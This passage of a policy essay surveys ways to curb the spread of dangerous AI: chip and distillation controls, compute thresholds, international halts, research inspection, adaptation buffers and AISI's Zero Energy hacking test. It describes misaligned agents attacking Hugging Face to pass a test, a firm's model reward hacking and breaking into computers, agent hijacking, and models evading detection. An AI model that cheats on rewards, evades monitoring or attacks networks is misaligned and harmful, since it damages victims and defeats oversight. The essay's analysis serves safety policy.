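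The American semiconductor industry's trade association called tracking the location of chips "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia has since weakened that objection by announcing that it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where their Nvidia processors are. But knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it or what they are training.

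The evidence that chip controls work is mixed. Chinese companies rented chips abroad on a large scale, which suggests that they could not get enough good ones at home. But they kept releasing more capable open-weight models despite the controls, according to Just Security. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. A former congressman writing in Townhall blames the controls for giving Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips. But China wanted a domestic chip industry anyway, and the number of chips shipped does not show how powerful they are.

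Even perfect controls on chip exports to China would do little to restrain some careless developers. A careless American company could still buy as many chips as it can afford, and anyone modifying a downloaded model needs far fewer chips than the original developer did.

### Customer checks and the June directive

A company that keeps its model weights private can choose its customers, and the leading companies set different limits. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong. OpenAI does too, but it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its rules. Google permits services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. The Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies are on a Pentagon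 list of firms with likely links to the Chinese military. This was legal because export law did not restrict the supply of AI services to such subsidiaries.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department lifted the restrictions within weeks, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

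The order came as a private letter, according to ChinaTalk. Its legal basis was uncertain. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses a hosted model sends it questions and receives answers without getting the weights. An essay in Harvard Law Review argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that such access is an export. Lawfare, however, considered the government's probable legal basis at least plausible on its face.

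The episode showed that a developer can withdraw a closed model everywhere within hours, which nobody can do with Kimi K3. But it also gave foreign customers a reason to want models that no government can switch off. Sakana, a leading Japanese laboratory, advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls. Lawfare reports that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". If many customers follow that advice, a measure meant to limit access to powerful AI will have moved them to systems that no supplier can monitor or repair.

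Customer checks do little about honest mistakes, since the trading firm would pass them. To prevent such mistakes, a supplier would also have to ask how the firm planned to train and test its system, and would need someone able to judge the answers.

### Distillation

The main American proposal against distillation is a U.S. House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Two members introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*; Congress Docket, same title). In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

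As introduced, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as using a closed American model without authorisation to train or improve another model. The attacker might get past access controls, use false credentials or break terms of service that forbid such training. Investigators could infer the attacker's purpose from the number, pattern and timing of the attacker's queries. Distillation with the owner's permission would remain legal.

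The State Department would have 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had carried out such attacks or sold the accounts used in them. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, says the government would publish a list of attackers. The government could add them to the Entity List or freeze their US assets through sanctions.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026) thinks existing laws against hacking and stealing trade secrets are probably too weak to stop organised, industrial-scale distillation. It supports the bill but wants it changed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. Another bill, introduced in October, would have a government standards agency work with companies on voluntary methods for detecting distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

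The government could also act under existing law. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the United States should punish large-scale fraud but not distillation itself. He says a ban on distillation would be impossible to enforce, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He expects that stopping the fraud would slow Chinese laboratories' progress without ending it, because they also do serious research of their own.

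Sanctions might deter a laboratory that hopes to sell abroad or buy American chips, but they would not affect models it had already published. Making distillation harder could reduce the risk of accidents, because a developer that can't copy a stronger model will take longer to build one it doesn't understand. This would help only until the developer achieved the same ability another way or someone else published a model that had it.

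### Open weights

Export law can restrict model weights before they are published but has little effect afterwards. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. King & Spalding, a law firm, notes that the rule excluded open-weight models and any closed model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration did not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. American export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public, so a developer could exempt a model from them by publishing it.

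A government that tried to stop an American developer from publishing would probably face a free-speech lawsuit. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to publish encryption code online. A panel of appeals judges sided with him in 1999, though the court later withdrew that decision in order to rehear the case. A judge might treat model weights differently from encryption code, because no person can read them.

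Khawam argues that export controls can still help after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the computing power needed to run the largest open-weight models. Smaller models run on consumer hardware, so they offer no such chokepoint.

The United States can do even less about weights that a Chinese company publishes in China. The American and British testing agencies assessed Kimi K3, but Moonshot did not need their approval to release it. Fedasiuk writes that some people in Washington want to restrict Chinese models or keep them out of American infrastructure, while many software engineers rely on these models and object to the cost. Under a ban, fewer American firms would alter the models, but firms in Brazil or Indonesia would be unaffected, and an accident there could still harm people in the United States.

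### Whom the rules for developers bind

Other laws regulate developers directly instead of controlling what they can obtain. Most apply to developers based on how much computing they use to train a model, sometimes combined with their revenue.

| Rule | Whom it mainly binds | A small firm that alters a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with the strictest duties normally starting at 10^25 operations | Usually becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes take more than a third of the original training computing |
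| California's frontier AI law | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Very unlikely to be covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Very unlikely to be covered |
| Illinois's frontier safety law | Frontier developers | Probably not covered |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The six American companies that signed, and only voluntarily | Not covered |

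The EU rules apply to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe, so they can cover a Chinese developer. Developers of models above the 10^25 threshold must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if the model is capable enough. American state laws rely more on requiring developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

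The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with national rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that companies training frontier models would have to write plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside review. Companies that only use other developers' tools would have the lightest duties. According to Lau and colleagues, one of the bill's two authors has been rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. The new version would also require audits when AI systems help build new models.

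These rules give the most supervision to the developers most likely to encounter a dangerous ability first. That makes sense if the leading developer is the main danger, and it spares small firms the expense. But the trading firm would fall below nearly every threshold. A newcomer that trains its own model efficiently may also stay below the thresholds, even though its system could be as dangerous as one that exceeded them a few years earlier.

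### Why a fixed limit on computing wears away

A limit on training computing restricts ability less each year, because better methods get more out of the same number of operations. If a law allows C operations and efficiency improves a-fold each year, a developer who obeys the law can after t years do what would once have taken

C × a^t

operations. At a sixfold gain a year, roughly the middle of the published estimates, the same computing does the work of 36 times as much after two years and 216 times as much after three. At threefold it does the work of nine times as much after two years, and at sixteenfold 256 times as much.

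If a model trained with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, has a dangerous ability, a developer could build an equally capable model two years later with about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a third of the EU's much lower threshold.

Regulators would have to divide the limit by *a* each year to keep the same level of ability out of reach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the limit. The panel could lower it whenever a model reached a known level of ability with less computing than before. But by then at least one developer would already have built that model, and others might be close behind.

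A lower limit is also harder to enforce. Using 10^24 operations within 100 days takes about 290 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, a developer could get the same result with about eight chips. Eight chips fit in a single server, which is harder for inspectors to find than hundreds of chips in one place.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the methods that save the most compute at large scale may save less in small training runs, so the real decline could be slower. Even so, a fixed limit mainly delays the spread of dangerous AI. To keep the limit effective, governments would also have to slow the research that makes training more efficient.

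### Two international plans

Two proposals for controlling AI worldwide differ mainly in whether the leading countries would also have to stop. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a non-proliferation policy aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, help protect model weights from theft, and require safeguards against misuse.

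Under the plan in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, the great powers could continue to develop AI, but each would deter the others from going too far. If one country's project threatened to give it dominance or to escape its control, a rival could sabotage the project. The rival might begin with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

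The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement that would stop the leading developers as well. Its two main parts are controls on chips and restrictions on research (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Governments would locate most of the world's AI chips and monitor them to make sure nobody was using them for large-scale training. Companies could keep selling access to existing models but could not try to build more capable ones.

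Keeping chips and model weights from terrorists would also keep them from many careless developers, so the first plan could reduce accidents as a side effect. The plan is less reliable when the careless developer is a great power or one of its companies, because a rival would have to notice the danger in time, judge it correctly and attack without starting a war. The MIRI agreement covers that case directly, but countries that distrust each other would have to accept much closer inspection.

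Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building some of the limits into the hardware. A chip could cap the number of calculations it does, or stop working until its owner renewed a licence. They acknowledge that not all the hardware measures are ready for use.

### How inspectors might check research

Research is harder to monitor than training because it needs fewer chips. Scher cites work by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But serious researchers would eventually need more chips to test their ideas on a larger scale, which would make them easier to detect.

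Inspectors could also look for the researchers able to advance frontier AI. Scher estimates that there are roughly tens of thousands of them. A government could offer rewards and protection to people who report secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member countries request a short-notice inspection of any site, though none has ever done so.

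One measure would have large AI companies declare themselves and accept regular monitoring. Inspectors could work inside them full-time, as inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could check the companies' code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Researchers could also register their plans in advance. This would mostly prevent accidental violations, so it might suit well-meaning developers who don't realise that their work is dangerous.

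One of Scher's more promising ideas relies on research needing fewer chips than training. A secret laboratory might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large data centre to train a powerful model with that method. If inspectors monitored all the large data centres, they could check each training run for undeclared methods. The laboratory could then use its discovery only on its hidden chips.

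Scher describes 28 measures to slow the spread of dangerous AI but is unsure how well they would work. The hardest problem is detecting a secret data centre. A secret project currently needs both chips and experts, and the experts could reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, chips may be enough, and a few hidden chips could replace experts whom inspectors might have found.

A ban would still discourage most researchers and investors. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a fixed amount of computing would become only about 1.4 times as effective after two years, instead of 36 times. Progress might not slow in proportion to effort, especially if a few skilled people or AI systems do most of the useful work.

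The United States and China are far from any such agreement. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for sharing information about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the latter an AI dialogue, and the next exchange was due by November. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers, the incident channel could help trace them quickly. Unlike either international plan, the channel doesn't limit chips, training or research.

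### Cost, evasion and concentrated power

Chip sellers object to the cost of controls. The Townhall article compares the current bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and the American industry lost business. The article, by a legislator who voted for that law, warns that customers may now turn to Chinese chips and then to the Chinese software that runs on them.

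Supporters of controls reply that gaining time is worth the drawbacks. George Whitesides, a co-sponsor of the October bill on distillation, said that every month America keeps its progress from China is "a month we gain to build the safeguards". That is a fair reply if companies use the time that way, but if they build stronger models instead, the same risk returns later with more capable models.

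Evasion is a more serious problem. The Atlantic Council compares AI with spyware, which dozens of countries agreed to control in 2013. Some countries never joined, others enforced the rules loosely, and companies set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest. When Israeli export controls restricted the spyware company QuaDream, it reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel. The Atlantic Council recommends persuading other countries to adopt the same rules, and tracking each company's owners, staff and investors instead of relying on lists of names.

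Deliberate evasion of the rules is less of a problem in preventing accidents than in preventing smuggling or theft, because most people who mean no harm obey the law when they know it applies to them. A small firm is unlikely to set up a subsidiary in another country just to avoid a safety test. But it may never learn that a rule exists, or may wrongly believe that its system is too weak to be covered.

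Controls can also concentrate power. If only a few companies are allowed to build or distribute powerful AI, everyone else depends on them. Fedasiuk warns that preventing all distillation would protect two or three leading laboratories and disadvantage all other developers. Scher warns that governments could spy on people or suppress political opponents with the tools used to monitor research.

One reply is that a halt like MIRI's would also bind the leading companies, so it would not simply protect their lead. But it would give inspectors and the governments behind them a great deal of power. Another reply is that high thresholds leave small developers free to compete, though this also means nobody checks their mistakes. A threshold low enough to cover the trading firm would put thousands of other small firms under supervision, most of them with harmless models.

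## Preparing for spread and making safety cheaper

Governments cannot supervise every firm that alters a downloaded model, so some researchers would rather prepare society for what those models may do. They accept that restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but doubt that anyone can stop it for long. Another approach is to make safety methods so cheap and easy that even careless developers use them.

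### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responded to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a plan that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had just published. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she thinks that trying to keep such AI from terrorists indefinitely would fail and take away people's freedom.

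Toner's main reason is that any given level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. A government can watch the most capable systems by monitoring a few enormous data centres, but to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as engineering smallpox, it has to watch more people every year. Toner imagines that building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with large enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

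Toner proposes using the lag between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what is coming and can prepare for it. Power grid operators could learn about the attacks they are likely to face, and software companies could use the best models to build new defences. Health agencies could stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. She offers these only as examples, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

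If people clearly foresee an ability F months before it first appears, and it becomes widely available L months after it appears, they have F + L months to put defences in place. Toner supports modest delays that increase L, such as keeping new models private at first. Better forecasting increases F. For example, developers run trials to measure how much a model helps a novice with the steps towards a biological weapon, and these can give warning before the help becomes dangerous.

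Toner doesn't promise that this will work. Several threats might arrive at once, or the defences might take too long. Someone might also discover a technique that makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking, in which case there would be no lag.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to sort such preparations. It traces harm from AI through five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and the first harm leads to wider damage. Restrictions on AI act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three.

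One example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal an arms manufacturer's secrets. The table also includes the trading firm, whose model might break into other companies' computers while trying to raise its recorded balance.

| Step | Aim | Against the deceptive emails | Against the trading firm's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Make dangerous use harder or more costly | Hide staff contact details | Banks and exchanges require a person to approve unusual actions |
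| Defend | Stop the use from causing harm | Train staff to recognise the emails | Other companies repair the security holes it could use |
| Remedy | Limit the damage after the first harm | Keep some false documents among the real ones | Victims restore their systems from backups, and insurers compensate them |

This scheme covers accidents, because Bernardi and colleagues include any use with a worrying chance of unintended harm, and they note that a system out of control may have no user. One of their ways to avoid harm, a credible threat of punishment, might make an indifferent company more careful about accidents, but it would not deter engineers who believe their model is safe.

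### The objection to extraordinary measures

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", go further than Toner. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue against what they call extraordinary government intervention. Such intervention has three features: it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, it burdens people who are not directly responsible for those harms, and it relies on emergency powers or executive orders instead of normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

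They call non-proliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if the government had neglected other defences in the meantime. They also fear that controls would have to expand from chips to open-weight models, and then to what researchers may publish or where they may work, so they ask supporters of controls where the expansion would stop. They do not oppose every restriction, though. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

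Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of the alternative is computer security. When worms (programs that copy themselves between computers) began causing billions of dollars in damage, people kept the internet open. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their software automatically and repaired it faster. Anyone can download automatic tools that have long found flaws on a scale no person can match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and today many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

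Their argument has a weakness that they partly acknowledge. Preparation needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they say the American government is bad at all of these. That may be why preparation has received so little attention, but it also makes preparation a less dependable alternative to controls.

The argument also applies better to misuse than to accidents. Restricting a company because a stranger might misuse its product burdens someone other than the wrongdoer. But if a company's own model breaks into other people's computers, the company is responsible for the harm, so a rule requiring it to isolate and monitor its models would burden the responsible party. After the incidents of 2026, the danger is also no longer purely hypothetical.

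### The case for open models

If people can adapt to powerful AI, developers have less reason to keep it closed. Bernardi and colleagues list several benefits of publishing weights, including more innovation, less concentrated power and more scrutiny by outsiders. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that an organisation can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone else, customise it, and rely on it without worrying that the supplier will change it or switch it off.

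These benefits also matter to defenders. In July 2026 an industry letter in favour of open weights gave the example of Hugging Face, which had used open models to defend itself. An investigator may need to show a model malicious code and ask how it works, and a closed model's filters can misclassify this as an attacker's request. A company may also not want to send its confidential records to a supplier during an emergency.

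Openness also helps researchers study misalignment. Jose and Stastny could test Anthropic's finding about reward hacking because Meta had published a model they could retrain. Without open-weight models, outsiders would have to rely more on what the leading companies chose to report about their own systems.

But AISI calls the risk that people will misuse published models "persistent and irreversible", and the same is true of hidden faults. The case for openness is therefore strongest for models too weak to cause a catastrophe even if they are badly misaligned. For stronger models, the case depends on whether other people's defences would hold.

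### Whether preparation answers accidents

Toner limits her argument to misuse, writing that her article is "not about risks from AI models themselves", also called loss of control or takeover. People have long experience with dangerous tools in the wrong hands and usually adapt over time, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves, so she is "much less sanguine that an adaptation-based strategy will help us there".

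Many preparations would still help against a misaligned system of about today's ability. Fixing a security hole closes it to both criminals and misaligned agents, and a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by either. But misaligned agents may be harder to anticipate than criminals. A bank knows that thieves want money, but few companies would have expected an attack like the one on Hugging Face, by agents trying to pass a test.

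A more basic problem is that an adaptation buffer exists only if an ability is safe with whoever has it first. If a frontier developer's own model goes wrong, the rest of the world may have no time to prepare. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that nobody outside OpenAI could have studied beforehand. After that summer's incidents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, and warned that detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough". Only the developer can provide that oversight inside its own laboratory.

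The buffer helps more against developers who reach the same ability later. By then, the leader may have discovered how such models go wrong, and others can prepare if the leader tells them.

### When a stronger AI could contain a weaker one

Some people would rely on frontier models to defend against everyone else's models. Toner gives the examples of using GPT-6 to stop hacking by GPT-5, or a later Claude to develop vaccines against viruses designed with an earlier one. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, as one part of preparing.

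Computer security suits this approach fairly well. A defending model can examine a company's source code before an attack begins, and the company can install the same defensive software on thousands of machines within hours. But even the strongest defence helps only where somebody has installed it. If it perfectly protects 95% of 10,000 organisations, a misaligned agent that needs only one place to copy itself still has 500 unprotected targets.

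Biology is less favourable. Even if a model designed a good vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients while the disease spread.

A defending AI that needs a person's approval for each action may be too slow to stop a weaker system that needs none. Giving the defender more freedom would make it faster but requires more trust in it, because it must have wide access to the networks it protects. If the defender is misaligned, that access could cause more harm than the weaker system would have. The defender therefore has to be reliably aligned and already working on the systems under attack, as well as more capable than the attacker.

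### The Zero Energy test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well the best models can attack computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network so far. Unlike AISI's earlier simulation, the 32-step attack on a company, Zero Energy had no built-in route for the attacker to find, and it was much better protected.

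The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the network had separate systems for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a login to the company's systems, and had to obtain a scrambled form of the chief password for the research systems. AISI gave the models only this objective. They formed theories about how the protected services worked, tested those theories and built their own tools.

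Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several conditions made the test easier than AISI had intended or than a real attack would be:

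- An error in the network's settings let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first.
- Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
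- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.

Unlike most companies' networks, this one was also small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI and the NCSC therefore do not treat the result as proof that AI can break into any well-defended organisation. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets, better tools or human help could make the models stronger.

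An earlier evaluation gives some reason to think active defenders would make a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model averaged 100% in tests of finding and exploiting security flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% in tests of avoiding detection, almost the same as the older model's 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed against the evaluation's fully hardened targets. A security team might therefore have caught the models in Zero Energy, but the test could not show this.

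The result also gives reason to doubt that forecasts will provide extra time to prepare. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Few organisations are better placed to make such a forecast, and it was wrong within the year. Anyone who relied on it would have had only the lag in which to prepare.

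### Months of warning and years of neglect

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they trail by four to six months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, so if the lag holds, an open equivalent could appear between January and March, only one to three months after AISI published its result.

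That is plenty of time to fix a single known flaw. Haigh wants organisations to fix such flaws within hours, because attackers move quickly once a flaw becomes public. In *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* (May 2025), the NCSC put the time between disclosure and attack at days and expected AI to shorten it further.

A few months help an organisation much less if its systems are old. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* describes the NCSC's latest annual report, which found decades-old basic security problems, particularly in industries such as energy. Some equipment in those industries was never meant to connect to the internet, and its owners may be unable to update it. Haigh advises taking such systems offline, but that is hard for a company that needs them every day.

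Cyberattacks that used AI increased from September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the NCSC's view that these attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and that AI had mainly made them faster, more persistent and cheaper. Existing remedies therefore still work, but the victims had already had a long time to apply them, so another five months might not change much.

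Slow defenders also have to contend with models that keep improving. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If open-weight models improved at the same pace, an organisation that took two years to replace its systems would then face models able to complete hacking tasks about 34 times as long as those models could complete when it began (2^(24/4.7) ≈ 34). AISI does not know whether the pace will continue, but the newest models had exceeded the trend by May.

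Adaptation buffers are therefore long enough for organisations with skilled staff and modern systems, but probably not for many others. AI companies can shorten the preparation by giving defenders early access to new models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, OpenAI was preparing such a programme in late 2025 and testing an AI agent that finds flaws in software and proposes repairs. A small hospital would still need someone to install those repairs. The least prepared organisations limit how much preparation helps overall, because a misaligned agent that could not break into a bank might break into the hospital instead and use its computers.

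### Making the least careful developer safer

Preparation reduces the harm that a misaligned system can do. Cheaper safety methods could make developers less likely to build one, and careful developers can share many of those methods at little cost.

Inoculation prompting is a good example, because it adds only a sentence or so to the training instructions. The trading firm could try it in an afternoon, although it has not worked in every experiment. But the firm would have a reason to use it only if it knew, or at least suspected, that its rewards encouraged cheating.

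Safer base models would help even developers who never read a safety paper. A few companies produce the open-weight models that thousands of others alter, so one improvement to Kimi or GLM would reach many careless users. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it changed the text the model first trained on and how it graded the model later in training. If the developers of open-weight models made similar changes, firms that downloaded those models would start with models that had fewer faults. The firms could still introduce new faults through their own training, but the original developers could reduce that risk by supplying training software with sensible defaults, such as a warning when a model's score rises suspiciously fast.

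Outside testers can find faults that a developer's own staff have missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US government testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. The flaws seemed useless to an attacker at first, but the testers combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. Government experts can't spend weeks with every small firm, but they could publish tests for those firms to run themselves. The firms would need to keep some tests out of their training data, since a model can learn to pass a familiar test.

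Incident reports would show other developers what to look for. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, under which developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. A separate British bill would require essential services, data centres and some IT companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Victims' reports could be especially valuable when a small developer keeps poor records.

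AI may also reduce the cost of safety research. In a study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated all ten alignment failures that the study targeted. A small laboratory that could rent such researchers would not have to hire specialists, who are scarce and expensive. But the automated researchers in the study had known failures to work on, whereas the trading firm does not know that its model has a fault. They also need tests that show whether a repair worked. After further training, Dubiński and colleagues' models passed ordinary tests but still misbehaved when a request resembled the original bad examples. An automated researcher that relied on ordinary tests could wrongly report that it had repaired such a model.

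### Whether cheaper safety encourages more risk

One objection is that developers will respond to better safety methods by deploying more dangerous systems, as states sometimes do in Stafford and colleagues' model. A simple example shows how this could cancel the benefit even without a rival. Suppose a developer chooses how powerful a system to deploy, x, and gains x from it. Its expected loss from accidents is

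x² / (2s)

where s measures how well its safety methods work. The developer does best by choosing x = s. If s is 1, it chooses a power of 1 and expects a loss of 0.5. If better methods raise s to 2, the loss at the old power would fall to 0.25, but the developer now chooses a power of 2 and expects a loss of 1. Its own profit has grown, but so has the danger to everyone else, if their losses rise and fall with the developer's.

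The result changes if the developer cannot get a more powerful system. A firm that already uses the strongest model it can download stays at a power of 1, so better methods halve the expected loss. The objection is therefore stronger for frontier developers, who decide how powerful to make their systems, than for firms that depend on other people's models. It is also weaker if extra power brings little extra profit.

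Safety research can also speed up AI progress. Companies first trained models on human feedback partly to make them follow people's intentions, and this also made chatbots much more useful and profitable. Fixing reward hacking would probably do the same, because a model that stops cheating on programming tasks has to learn to program. Automated researchers that can fix alignment failures may also be able to improve a model's abilities.

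Developers can limit this by choosing what to share. Tests for hidden faults, descriptions of incidents and methods for monitoring agents reveal relatively little about how to build a stronger model. Better training methods reveal more, and Stafford and colleagues found that whether to share them with a rival depends on how hostile the rival is and how far behind it is. A firm that alters a public model is not in the race, so helping it work safely has few of these drawbacks.
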